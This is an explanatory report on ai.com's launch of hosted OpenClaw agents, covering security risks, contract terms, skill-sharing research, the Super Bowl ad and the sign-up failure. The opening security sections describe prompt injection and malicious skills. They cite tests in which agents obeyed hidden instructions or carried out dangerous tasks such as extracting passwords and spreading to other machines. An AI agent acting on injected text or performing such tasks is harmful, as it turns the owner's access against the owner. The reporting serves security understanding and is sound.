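Attackers can reach an agent through the material it reads, through the skills it installs, or by posing as one of its owner's devices, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). The first route, known as prompt injection, is the hardest to block. The attacker puts text in a web page, message or file, and the agent wrongly treats it as instructions from its user.

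A stranger who knows only the owner's email address may be able to influence an agent, because the model receives the owner's request and the contents of the stranger's email as parts of the same text. Developers can mark the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it. Both measures help, but neither works every time, because the model has no separate channel that only the owner can write to.

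The problem persisted in October 2026. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes a test of 30 cases in which emails, files or web pages carried hidden instructions. The attack succeeded in seven cases (23.3 percent) against OpenAI's Codex and five (16.7 percent) against Claude Code, a difference of only two cases. Both are coding agents from leading laboratories, so the figures do not apply directly to OpenClaw. But a success rate near one in six is high for an attack that is easy to repeat.

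Results for OpenClaw itself look worse. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites tests of OpenClaw's default protections against 47 attack scenarios, with an average defence rate of 17 percent. Instructions hidden in outside content were among the attacks the protections handled worst.

OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). This is a reasonable way to manage bug reports, because no patch exists for the general problem, but it means the project's list of vulnerabilities understates the risk. Only 11 of the 470 security advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined concern the text the model reads.

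### Malicious skills

OpenClaw treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions, so a malicious skill does not have to trick the model as a hostile email does. In February 2026, researchers uncovered ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3 percent of which offered a harmless-looking service but required the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first.

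There are fewer distinct malicious skills than such counts suggest, because attackers publish the same skill many times under different names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 cases from ClawHub, all confirmed by hand, but counts republished copies separately. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills, 193 remained, and they judged 148 of those to be malicious. They also rechecked the 157 skills that an earlier survey of 98,380 had labeled malicious, and agreed that 95 of them were malicious, or roughly one in a thousand of all the skills surveyed. The true share may well be higher, since surveys miss some malicious skills.

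ClawHub now scans the skills people upload. By June 2026 it displayed results from the malware service VirusTotal and from Nvidia's SkillSpector, along with five checks by a language model, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026). It later added a scanner from Tencent. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector gave 45.8 percent of ClawHub's skills a warning against installation. Warnings this common give users very little information.

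The same team ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, the best of those used by public catalogues, missed 4.9 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8 percent of the harmless ones. If only 160 out of 100,000 skills are malicious, as the earlier survey implies, the scanner would catch about 152 of them and flag nearly 17,800 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be correct. The best scanner overall, which no catalogue used, missed 7.0 percent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones.

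Many of the false alarms came from skills that have a good reason to handle passwords or other sensitive data. Yang and colleagues improved one scanner by rewriting its instructions to address these mistakes, so scanners can probably improve further. For now, users still have to judge a skill themselves or trust its author.

### Exposed machines and missed updates

The gateway should accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but many owners open it to the internet, either on purpose or by misconfiguring a cloud server. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, of which more than 15,000 had known flaws that let an outsider run commands.

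The larger figure may be wrong. OpenClaw's homepage repeats an estimate from the magazine Fast Company that half a million systems run the software in total. The two numbers can both be right only if nearly every owner had exposed the gateway or the number of installations fell sharply. The smaller figure matters more because an outsider could take over those machines directly.

Researchers filed the 470 advisories on OpenClaw's security flaws between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. The gateway accounted for 121 of them, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones, and the messaging channels for another 119. A common mistake in the channels was identifying permitted senders by details that users of the messaging app can change. Suwansathit and colleagues also show that three flaws, none of them rated critical, together gave an attacker complete control of the computer. They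 attribute this to OpenClaw's design, in which each component makes its own trust decisions.

A high count of advisories partly reflects attention. OpenClaw was famous, its code was public, and the first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit. Finding flaws also lets developers fix them, but each fix protects only the owners who install it, and most owners seem to have been more interested in things other than security. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined more than 25,000 posts from Reddit forums about OpenClaw and classed 162 of them, less than 1 percent, as relevant to security. Those 162 posts and 180 reports on GitHub contained 521 weaknesses of 59 kinds, and no single remedy covered them all.

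OpenClaw now has a command that checks an installation for common mistakes and repairs a few of them. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, simplified installation and redesigned the interface. The Register, a technology news site, criticised the release for still leaving the sandbox off by default and storing passwords unencrypted.

### What hosting can and cannot fix

A company that runs OpenClaw for its customers can deal with most of the problems in the last few paragraphs. It can keep every gateway behind its own login, install fixes everywhere on the day they are released, and limit customers to skills that its staff have examined. A malicious skill that gets through infects a rented machine rather than the customer's laptop, although it may still reach any account the customer has connected.

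A hosting company also has to keep its customers apart, a problem home users don't have. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted owner per gateway, and its security guide warns against letting people who do not trust each other share one. A host should give each customer a separate gateway and separate credentials, and ideally a separate machine. ai.com's homepage describes an agent "with its own computer", which would fit this advice but costs more than a shared system. The host would also have to set up the separation between customers itself. Suwansathit and colleagues found 39 advisories about OpenClaw's sandbox, whose strength depended entirely on how the operator configured it. A break-in at the host could expose every customer's mailbox at once.

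The early hosted products had mixed results. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 dangerous tasks, such as mapping a network or extracting stored passwords, and counted how often the agents carried them out.

| Product | Where it runs | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | Hosted | 16.0% |
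| OpenClaw | Owner's computer | 19.4% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | Hosted | 29.6% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | Hosted | 40.8% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | Owner's computer | 49.5% |
| QClaw (Tencent) | Owner's computer | 54.9% |

The ranking does not isolate the effect of hosting, because the products used different language models. Many of the "attacks" were ordinary commands that an administrator might run, such as listing network connections. OpenClaw's 19.4 percent is hard to reconcile with the 17 percent defence rate in the other set of tests, probably because the two sets contain very different attacks.

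One comparison in the study is more informative because KimiClaw and plain OpenClaw both ran on the same Kimi model. KimiClaw carried out 67 percent of the tasks that involved spreading to other machines on a network, while OpenClaw carried out 8 percent. There were only about a dozen such tasks, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute it to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools. So a company that builds a friendlier product on OpenClaw can make the agent less safe than the original, and Marszalek did not explain in his post what ai.com had done to make it safer.

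Prompt injection is a risk whether the agent runs on ai.com's servers or on a Mac mini at home. An agent that sorts a customer's mail has to read messages from strangers, and any of them could contain hostile instructions. A host can limit the damage by blocking certain actions or by asking the customer before the agent sends, deletes or pays for anything. Those requests only help if the customer reads them, and someone who gets forty a day will probably start approving them without reading.

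## What ai.com promised and what its terms said

On Friday 6 February 2026, two days before Marszalek described ai.com as a secure implementation of OpenClaw, his company published a longer list of promises. The announcement, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI*, set the official launch for Sunday, alongside the Super Bowl commercial, and did not mention OpenClaw. The company also posted contract terms, dated 5 and 6 February, in which it promised customers much less.

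### Now, soon and "exploring"

The company said anyone could "now" generate a personal agent that organised work, sent messages, took actions across apps and built projects. Customers only had to choose a handle for themselves and another for the agent, which would be ready within 60 seconds. Starting was free, and paid subscriptions would add "enhanced capabilities" and more input tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure how much text a model reads.

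The company gave no prices and did not say how much a free agent could do. A limit on tokens matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent usually resends its growing record of the task to the model at every step. Moving a dentist appointment might take a dozen steps, each sending more text than the one before.

In its most striking examples, the company said users would "soon" be able to have their agents trade stocks, automate workflows, run daily tasks from a calendar and update a dating profile. It is hard to see how an agent could organise anyone's work without a calendar, so the company was promising less for the first day than its opening sentences suggest.

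The company was only "actively exploring" financial services integrations, agent marketplaces and "human and agency co-social networks" (presumably "agent"). The lack of financial integrations doesn't fit well with the promise about stocks, since an agent cannot trade without some connection to a broker. Perhaps the company meant the agent to log in and use the broker's website as a person would, which needs no integration but is easier to get wrong. On the night, visitors could only reserve a handle.

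Engadget found the offer "notably lacking in hard details" and could not tell whether ai.com had its own AI models or licensed them. In its terms, the company says that third-party large language models generate the agent's output, at least "in part", and calls its service "merely a conduit" to them.

### The companies behind the name

Customers of ai.com have a contract with a company called Mentat Forge. The contract has two versions. The *User Terms and Conditions* (2026) of 5 February names the provider as Mentat Forge, Inc., a Nevada corporation with a postal address in Tyler, Texas. The *User Terms and Conditions* (2026) of 6 February names it as Mentat Forge Research Pte. Ltd. of Singapore. Both versions state that they apply to users worldwide, but the Nevada company also issued the *U.S. Privacy Notice* (2026), so its terms are evidently the ones for Americans. Neither version names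 Crypto.com.

Marszalek was probably planning some kind of agent service before OpenClaw existed and adopted OpenClaw later. On 3 November 2025 the Singapore company applied to register "ai.com" as a trademark in Britain for services including "hosting of autonomous software agents", according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/046* (2025). The filing is only moderate evidence of his plans, because applicants often list far more services than they intend to sell, and this one also covers home loans, voice cloning and advice about wills.

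The Nevada company filed a matching application in the United States on the same day. An examiner raised objections in March 2026, and the application was still pending after that, according to *AI.COM Trademark*, a page on Gleanmark, which republishes trademark records. Among other things, the examiner required the company to disclaim part of the mark, which means stating that it claims no exclusive right to certain words on their own. Examiners usually ask for this when the words merely describe the product, as "AI" does for AI software. Marszalek controls the address, but he may not be able to stop competitors from using similar names.

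The two companies also applied for names closer to Marszalek's older business. The UK Intellectual Property Office published an application for "AI cash" in the same issue, and Gleanmark's *AIUSD Trademark* records one for "AIUSD" from October 2025. Both cover software for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. They also cover software for granting limited payment permissions, which would suit an agent allowed to spend $50 without asking but not $5,000. So the "financial services integrations" in the announcement may have included the company's own currency.

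### Isolated environments and user-specific keys

The company said that every agent operates in a "dedicated secure environment" and that it encrypts each customer's data with "user-specific keys".

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If each customer has a separate key, a thief who steals one can read only that customer's files, rather than everyone's as with a shared key. Separate keys also make deletion easier, because the company can destroy a customer's key and leave their files unreadable even in old backups. Running each agent in a separate sandbox isolates programs in a similar way, so a hijacked agent should not be able to read other customers' files.

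These measures are sensible, and they address the problem of keeping customers apart, which OpenClaw leaves to the host. But encryption protects stored data only until somebody needs to use it. If a customer asks whether their landlord has replied about a deposit, the agent has to fetch the emails, decrypt them and pass the text to a model, which cannot read encrypted text. Because ai.com relies on other companies' models, the text then goes to one of those companies. Encryption can protect the text in transit, but the model provider has to decrypt it on arrival.

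At least two companies' computers therefore handle the readable email, and the model provider may keep a copy. In its *Privacy Notice*, ai.com calls itself a "secure layer" between the customer and the model providers, and says the providers' terms apply to whatever it sends them. It does not name the providers there, so customers would not know whose terms to read.

The announcement also leaves out who holds the encryption keys. In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app such as Signal, only the users' devices have the keys, so the company cannot read the messages. ai.com did not claim to offer this kind of encryption, which would be difficult to combine with an agent that works overnight while the customer's phone is off, because the company's servers need some way to unlock the data without the customer. An employee with enough access could then read the data, and a court could order the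 company to hand it over. Some processors can reduce this risk by running a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot inspect, but the company did not mention using them.

Agents are also "restricted to their user's capability limits", according to the announcement. Taken literally, this means an agent can do only what its user could do. That should stop it from opening a stranger's mailbox, but not from emptying its user's mailbox or selling all the user's shares. Isolation doesn't stop prompt injection either, because the attacker's text arrives in the user's own email.

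The company does make some useful privacy commitments. It says it will not train its "internal models" on customers' prompts or their agents' output, and that it will erase a customer's data when the account closes. The *U.S. Privacy Notice* says that sharing some account details with partners may count as a "sale" under California law, but that this never includes conversations with the agent. The training promise does not bind the model providers. Large providers generally don't train on business customers' text unless the customer agrees, so the risk may be small, but it depends on contracts that ai.com has not published.

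### Agents that build and share their own skills

The company called self-improvement its "key differentiating feature". It said that an agent that lacked some ability would build it, and that ai.com would share the improvement with millions of other agents. Marszalek said this would speed up the arrival of AGI.

The company would most likely do this with skills, the packages of instructions that OpenClaw already uses. Suppose an agent is booking a court at a tennis club with an awkward website. It fails twice, then finds the right order of pages and saves the steps as a skill. The company tests the skill, removes anything private and adds it to a shared catalogue. When another customer wants a court at the same club, their agent loads the skill and books it on the first try.

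*SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system much like this for OpenClaw. The system collects session records from many users' agents, including the request, the agent's actions, any feedback and the final answer, and uses them to revise the current set of shared skills. The argument for pooling records is that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a quirk. For example, if a tennis booking fails for one person, that person's membership may have expired, but if it fails for 200 people, the skill is probably wrong.

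This kind of pooling is hard to reconcile with ai.com's documents. SkillClaw needs records of whole sessions, but ai.com's *Privacy Notice* says the company uses a customer's data "solely" for that customer's isolated environment. Under the *User Terms and Conditions*, customers own whatever their agents produce, so if a skill counts as output, the company would seem to need the customer's permission to give it to anyone else. The lawyers may have meant to handle this with another clause, in which customers waive claims over outputs that resemble theirs, but asking customers to opt in would be more straightforward.

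Sharing skills is also different from improving the model. A model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. A skill adds a page of instructions to the text the model reads, without changing the weights. *SkillOS* (2026) kept the weights of the model that carried out the tasks fixed and trained a second, small model to write and maintain its skills. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the success rate was 61.2 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for the best earlier method. The gains were generally smaller on single questions that test reasoning, perhaps because reasoning problems have fewer repeated procedures than chores do.

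When ai.com made its announcement, there was little evidence that agents could write useful skills for themselves. *SkillsBench* (2026), from the same month, tested this by having an agent write skills for a task in one session and giving them to a fresh agent in another. In all three set-ups, the fresh agent scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than an agent with no skills. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the score by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

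Even good skills can do harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, cites SkillsBench figures in which curated skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks, in the worst case by 39.3 points. This happened mainly where the model could already do the task and the skill gave it conflicting advice. (The survey also puts the average loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points, probably because it used an earlier version of the benchmark.)

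Results have improved since February. In May, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reported that skills an agent wrote for itself beat having none but remained below human-written ones. By October, *Skill∞* (2026) had outperformed human-curated skills with a method that revises skills automatically. Its pass rate on SkillsBench was 60.7 percent, against 56.4 percent with human-curated skills and 45.5 percent with none. Skills that the same model wrote without this process still did slightly worse than none, at 42.9 percent, and human-curated skills still did better in three of the eight subject areas. The evidence in February did not support ai.com's claim that agents can build missing abilities, but this now looks achievable, provided that something tests and revises what the agents write.

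The claim about AGI is much weaker, because a skill seems to help mainly with the tasks it covers. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tested OpenClaw on tasks in Apple's desktop software and compared it with AgentS3, a system of several cooperating agents that uses no skills, and with a simpler baseline. With Claude as its model and a relevant skill, OpenClaw completed 89.4 percent of the tasks, against 84.3 percent for AgentS3 and 55.9 percent for the baseline. On tasks that no skill covered, this lead largely disappeared, and OpenClaw did worse than the baseline with five of the eight models tested. The uncovered tasks were harder for every system, but that doesn't explain why OpenClaw lost its advantage.

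A shared catalogue would therefore make agents better at errands that some agent has already run. That could be very useful to customers, and fewer of their errands would be new as the catalogue grew. However, most definitions of AGI require a system to handle unfamiliar problems, and that still depends mainly on the underlying model. ai.com could help improve models by training them on its customers' sessions, but it has promised not to. It would probably contribute to AGI mainly through the fees it pays to the companies that develop the models.

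### A "decentralized network"

Marszalek described his vision as "a decentralized network of billions of agents". In cryptocurrency, "decentralized" generally means that no single owner can shut the system down or expel a user. Bitcoin, for example, keeps copies of its transaction record on thousands of computers with different owners. Agents in a decentralized network would run on machines that their owners control, exchange skills without going through one company, and keep working if that company closed.

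ai.com's documents describe a service that is close to the opposite of a decentralized network. The company supplies each agent's environment, runs the accounts and assigns the handles, which are pages on a web address it controls. The Singapore company's *User Terms and Conditions* let it change or discontinue the service and close an account for any reason it deems appropriate. Customers may not copy or reverse-engineer the software, so nobody else can legally run a part of the network. A person who installs OpenClaw on a Mac mini has a more decentralized agent than any ai.com customer would have.

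Marszalek was describing a vision, and he might open the network to other operators later. He may also have used "decentralized" loosely, to mean many separate agents instead of one central AI. A technical paper, like the ones Bitcoin and many later cryptocurrencies began with, could show which he meant, but ai.com does not appear to have published one, or an outside security audit. In October 2026 its homepage, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*, still described a decentralized network as the company's mission, but apart from the sign-up page it linked only to company news, social media accounts and legal documents.

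### What customers agree to

Companies often sell agents under contracts written for "passive, predictable software", according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing in which the large law firm Clifford Chance warns business customers of a gap in liability. Parts of ai.com's terms fit this description. The *User Terms and Conditions* prohibit "any automated use of the system, such as using scripts to send messages", even though the product's purpose is to send messages automatically.

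But the terms also cover agents. Section 7 warns that the service may browse the internet, execute commands and modify files on its own, and the terms assign most of that risk to the customer.

Section 4 has the broadest rule about responsibility. The company will assume that all activity from an account comes from its rightful owner, and the owner is liable for any use of the service, even without the owner's "knowledge, authority or consent". The clause appears beside a duty to keep login details safe, so it is probably meant mainly for cases of stolen passwords. The company could still argue that "any and all activity" includes whatever the agent does.

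Customers also guarantee that they have written consent from every identifiable person in their inputs. This would be inconvenient for chatbot users, but it is close to impossible for users of an agent, because the company's *Privacy Notice* counts information from connected applications as possible input, and a connected mailbox contains messages from hundreds of people. A customer who lets the agent read an inbox without getting everyone's written consent is probably in breach from the first day.

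Under the indemnity in section 9, a customer who breaches the terms may have to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any resulting claims. The indemnity also covers claims that arise from the customer's "use of the Services", so if an agent sends a libellous email and the victim sues ai.com, the company can ask the customer to pay. In return, the company indemnifies the customer only against claims that the service infringes a patent, copyright or trademark.

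Customers cannot easily rely on the announcement, because in section 12 of the terms they acknowledge that they do not rely on any statement outside the terms. That would include the promise that agents remain "fully under the user's control". In the terms, the company says that it encrypts customers' data and keeps it private, but in section 7 it declines to guarantee that any content "will be secure or not lost or altered".

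Under the Nevada company's terms, disputes go to a private arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, and customers cannot join a class action. They may still bring an individual case in a small-claims court. Customers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of first accepting the terms, but the ban on class actions still applies. Anyone who accepted the terms on the night of the Super Bowl had until about 10 March to opt out, long before an agent was available.

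The Singapore company's terms send disputes to arbitration in Singapore under Singapore law, with no opt-out and no exception for small claims. They also show signs of haste, since section 8 refers readers to section 10 for the rules on individual claims, but section 10 of that version is about privacy. Both sets of terms allow users aged 16 and over, but the Singapore company's privacy notice says the service is not for anyone under 18.

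### A $5,000 mistake

Suppose ai.com's agents could trade stocks and its February 2026 terms still applied. An American on the free tier owns 500 shares trading at $50 each and tells the agent to sell them if the price falls below $40. The agent misreads the broker's page and sells immediately. By the time the user notices, the price has risen to $60, and buying the shares back costs $5,000 more than the sale brought in.

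The broker is unlikely to help, because it received a valid order from a logged-in customer. The model's developer is also unlikely to help, because the user has no contract with it, even though ai.com's terms make the developer and the user responsible for the output. The only other company the user could turn to is Mentat Forge, Inc.

The company would first argue that it owes nothing. It provides the service "as is", and in section 6 the customer agrees that the only remedy for unsatisfactory output is to stop using the service. Section 8 excludes liability for all damages, direct or indirect. If an arbitrator still held the company liable, the same section would cap the amount at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Section 2.8 lowers the cap to $50 for features labelled beta. The homepage has a "beta" label, so the lower cap might well apply, although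 the customer could argue that the label does not make every part of the service a beta feature.

The $20 subscription in this table is an invented price for comparison.

| Customer | Paid in the past year | Most the company would owe | Share of the $5,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | $0 | $100 | 2% |
| Free user, beta feature | $0 | $50 | 1% |
| Subscriber at $20 a month | $240 | $240 | 4.8% |
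| Subscriber at $20 a month, beta feature | $240 | $50 | 1% |

A customer would have to pay about $417 a month for the ordinary cap to cover the whole loss.

A user who wins the full $100 allowed under the cap could still end up about $100 worse off, because the user pays the filing fee for arbitration, which has been roughly $200 for consumers in recent years. Small-claims court is usually cheaper, and most American states allow claims of $5,000 there, but the cap applies in court too.

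To recover the full $5,000, the user has to show that the cap does not apply. Section 8 exempts gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct and any liability that the law does not allow a company to limit. A misread price is probably ordinary negligence at most. The case would be much stronger if the company had known for weeks that its agents were misreading that broker's page and had let them keep trading, or if it had told customers that the agent asks for approval before every trade when it knew this was false. The user would need the company's internal records to prove either. If the beta cap applied, the company could also claim that the exceptions do not count, because section 2.8 sets the $50 limit "notwithstanding" section 8.

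The law would be more favorable to a user in Britain or the European Union, because courts there can strike out unfair consumer terms and the *User Terms and Conditions* of the Singapore company preserve any consumer rights that a contract cannot remove. The contract's dispute procedure would be worse for that user, however, because it requires arbitration in Singapore, which can easily cost thousands of dollars. The practical course would be to sue in a local court and ask the judge to disregard the arbitration clause.

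## The Super Bowl advertisement and the site failure

ai.com's commercial ran at 9:55 pm Eastern time on Sunday 8 February 2026, in the fourth quarter, with the Seattle Seahawks leading the New England Patriots 22–7. The time and score come from EDO's *Every Super Bowl 2026 Ad* (2026), a ranking by a company that measures how people respond to television advertising. Marszalek had published his post about OpenClaw almost two hours earlier. The game drew an average of 124.9 million viewers, according to Dubach, in *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad*.

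In the commercial, two glowing objects circle each other in space, collide and form the ai.com logo. *The Frontier Myth in Motion* (2026), an article in Caltech's student newspaper, The California Tech, describes them as meteors that perhaps stand for a user and an agent. The words "AGI is coming. Get your @handle now." then appear, followed by three sample handles, @mark, @sam and @elon, which presumably refer to Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The commercial never shows an agent doing a task, and it doesn't explain what AGI is or why anyone would want a handle.

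Two days later, Marszalek explained how the commercial came about on TBPN, a live online talk show about technology. He bought the slot in May 2025, a month after the domain, when he had an idea but no product. His company started building an agent in mid-2025, but it "just didn't click" until Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, late that year. The company then added parts of OpenClaw's architecture. Marszalek decided to use the slot for ai.com only a couple of weeks before the game, and could otherwise have given it to Crypto.com or his prediction-markets business. He agreed that the commercial felt rushed because it had been made quickly. It probably didn't include a demonstration because the product was unfinished.

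### What the commercial cost

The slot probably cost about $8 million. Peter Lazarus, who runs advertising sales for NBC Sports, told Fortune (2026) that 30 seconds cost $8 million on average and that a handful of slots sold for $10 million or more, a record. When one of TBPN's hosts put ai.com's slot at $8 million, Marszalek did not correct the figure. He had bought the slot nine months ahead, and nothing suggests he paid a record price.

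Tom's Hardware's *AI.com's $85 million Super Bowl ad campaign falls foul* (2026) gives a higher figure of $15 million for the ad, which it adds to the $70 million for the domain. The only visible basis for the figure in the article is a joke posted on X that priced a "1 minute superbowl ad" at $15 million, but the commercial lasted 30 seconds.

Even so, $15 million may be close to what the whole campaign cost. Dubach estimates that an advertiser with an $8 million slot spends $16 million to $23 million in total, including production, performers and the other airtime that comes with the deal. ai.com hired no celebrities and made its commercial in two weeks, so its total was probably near the bottom of that range or below it.

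### Nine times the median advertisement

EDO ranked the commercial first of the 98 airings on its list. ai.com scored 910, one point more than a trailer for the film *Minions & Monsters*. The median commercial shown during the game has a score of 100, so ai.com scored 9.1 times the median, a figure that has been widely quoted. In one place, EDO's ranking page wrongly says that ai.com beat the "average" airing by this factor. A few very high scores pull the average up to about 140, so ai.com scored about 6.5 times the average.

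The score measures extra online activity immediately after an airing. EDO's *Ai.com, Universal Pictures, and Lay’s Win Most Engaging Super Bowl LX Ads* (2026) gives website visits and brand searches as examples. EDO logs when the commercial airs and then checks search activity minute by minute, according to *Insights from EDO*, an explanation from VAB, a television advertising trade group. EDO's slides show a window of roughly two to five minutes, sometimes longer, and a projected baseline for activity without the commercial.

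Suppose people normally search for a brand 100 times a minute, and for five minutes after its commercial they search 2,100 times a minute. EDO would credit the commercial with the 10,000 extra searches. The score doesn't measure whether those people found a working website, signed up or ever came back.

A window this short favours commercials that give viewers a reason to pick up their phones at once. ai.com was offering usernames, and the good ones would go first. Lay's, in third place, promised free crisps to the first 100,000 people who scanned a code. Vagueness probably helped ai.com too, because viewers had to look it up to find out what it was, which few people need to do for a familiar brand like Budweiser.

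Rankings based on opinion had different winners. Budweiser's commercial came first in USA Today's rating, according to The California Tech, but scored 406 with EDO. Google's commercial for Gemini came first in the Kellogg School's annual review, according to Tech Brew's *The AI bowl was a rerun of 2022* (2026), but scored 81 with EDO, below the median. Anthropic's two commercials for Claude scored about 280 each with EDO, but the measurement firm iSpot found that viewers liked Anthropic's advertising less than they liked 97 percent of Super Bowl commercials from the past five years, according to Gazetteer SF's *Slopper Bowl LX*.

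EDO says that the behaviour it counts predicts future sales, but it has a financial interest in that claim because it sells the counts. Toyota, one of its customers, uses the figures to judge whether its commercials are reaching people but had not linked them to direct sales, according to AdExchanger. A search for a car can be an early step towards buying one, but ai.com had no agent to offer on the night of the game, so its score is good evidence of curiosity but almost no evidence of use or satisfaction.

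A second company, the internet firm Cloudflare, confirmed the curiosity with a different measure. Cloudflare runs a free public service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites' servers for browsers. *Super Bowl LX Internet Traffic Report* (Tomé and Belson, 2026) found that lookups for ai.com rose to about 500 times their normal level. The next-highest advertiser, the Christian campaign He Gets Us, reached about 32 times its normal level.

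That gap exaggerates ai.com's lead, since a site with few regular visitors can multiply its traffic much more easily than a busy one. But Cloudflare's count includes people who saw an error page, because the lookup happens before the browser contacts the website.

### How the site failed

Within minutes of the commercial, users reported that ai.com was unreachable or that the sign-up process kept failing and restarting, according to Tom's Hardware. Marszalek wrote on X that the company had "prepared for scale, but not for THIS". He later added that the site was "hitting Google rate limits (which are at their absolute global maximum)". Those limits, which cap how many requests Google accepts in a given time, affected sign-ups because the only way to register was a button marked "continue with Google".

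Websites use a standard called OAuth for this kind of sign-in, and it usually works like this:

1. The browser loads the ai.com page from ai.com's servers.
2. The visitor presses the button, and the page sends the browser to Google with ai.com's ID and a list of the data it wants.
3. Google asks the visitor to log in, if necessary, and to approve the request.
4. Google sends the browser back to ai.com with a one-time code.
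5. ai.com's server exchanges the code with Google for confirmation of who the visitor is.
6. ai.com creates an account and records the handle.

Google limits how quickly an application can gain new users, which would stop a visitor before step 4. Google's *OAuth Application Rate Limits* states that visitors over the limit see a Google error page labelled "Error 403: rate_limit_exceeded". A user of another program posted the full text in the support forum thread *Google Cloud Sign-in Limit Rate*. The message was that the app had reached its sign-in limit "for now" and that the user could try again later.

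The cap is a security measure. *New OAuth protections to reduce risk from malicious apps* (Camery, 2018), written by a Google product manager, explains that it limits how far a malicious application can spread. Each application's quota depends on its history, its developer's reputation and how risky it seems. A new service that gains tens of thousands of users in a minute looks a lot like a malicious application that is spreading.

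The number of people who tried to sign up that night is not public, and neither is ai.com's quota. Suppose 100,000 new people try every minute, Google admits 10,000 a minute, and everyone who fails tries again a minute later.

| Minute | New visitors | Retries | Total attempts | Admitted | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 | 5.3% |
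| 3 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 280,000 | 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 270,000 | 370,000 | 10,000 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 360,000 | 460,000 | 10,000 | 2.2% |

After five minutes, 50,000 people have an account and 450,000 don't. If no more visitors arrive, Google needs another 45 minutes to let in everyone who is still trying. Many would give up, which would shorten the queue but lose their sign-ups. ai.com could not fix this by adding servers, because the limit is on Google's side.

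### Whether Google was to blame

Marszalek's explanation fits the reports of repeated sign-up failures but not the reports that ai.com was unreachable, because a browser loads ai.com's page before it contacts Google. Either ai.com's own servers or something between them and users was probably overloaded too. Each problem can make the other worse, since people who fail at Google often go back and reload ai.com's page.

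Tom's Hardware found the explanation plausible based on Marszalek's post and the single sign-in button, but it had no data from Google or ai.com. The X user who joked that the company had forgotten to turn on autoscaling, which adds servers automatically as traffic rises, also offered no evidence.

Marszalek said on TBPN that the site had "intermittent problems for some people" but largely held up. The published transcript also has him saying "we forgot all the stuff that you usually would expect, auto scaling and whatnot". "We forgot" is almost certainly a transcription error for "we've got", since he had just praised his engineers and the transcript contains many obvious errors. He did not mention Google's limits in that interview.

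His phrase "absolute global maximum" is also hard to interpret. Google's help page describes quotas for individual applications but no maximum for all of them. Perhaps Google had already raised ai.com's quota as far as it was willing to. According to the page, the cap applies to applications that request access to user data, and it is unclear how much data ai.com requested at sign-up.

Even if Google's cap caused most of the trouble, ai.com could have planned for it. Google publishes the rule, shows developers how close they are to the limit, and tells them to expect a reply within five business days if they request a higher quota. There was time for that in the two weeks before the game, though Google might have refused or granted too little. It would have been safer to collect email addresses in a simple form and ask people to connect a Google account later.

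Coinbase, a rival of Marszalek's company Crypto.com, had to throttle traffic after its own Super Bowl commercial in 2022, according to *Coinbase briefly struggles to handle more traffic than it's 'ever encountered'* (Smith, 2022). Crypto.com advertised during the same game.

The outage seems to have been short. Tom's Hardware says the company "soon" restored the service, and Cripps, in *AI.com Overwhelms Its Own Website After a Fourth-Quarter Big Game Ad*, says the site was "briefly" offline. Neither gives a length in minutes. IBTimes UK wrote that viewers got "No product. No sign-up. Just a broken link". It was right about the product, but many people did get through to the sign-up.

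ai.com was not the only advertiser with technical trouble that night. Salesforce and the YouTuber MrBeast offered $1 million to the first person to solve a puzzle, and many entrants had to wait for their registration emails, according to Government Technology's *Did Super Bowl ads cause tech glitches for their advertisers?*.

### What 300,000 sign-ups were worth

Visitors who got through received their handles and a place in a queue, not the agent the company had promised within 60 seconds. The sign-up also asked for credit card details, which puzzled Gazetteer SF's writer.

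Less than two days after the commercial, Marszalek told TBPN that about 300,000 people had signed up, or one for every 416 people in the average audience. No outside source has confirmed the number, and he had an interest in reporting a large one. It is believable given how much interest EDO and Cloudflare measured, but it may count some people more than once. Short usernames can be valuable, so a person with several Google accounts had a reason to sign up with each one.

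If the number is right, the cost of each sign-up depends on how much of the spending one includes:

| Spending included | Total | Cost per sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| The slot alone | $8 million | $27 |
| The whole campaign, as estimated | $15 million | $50 |
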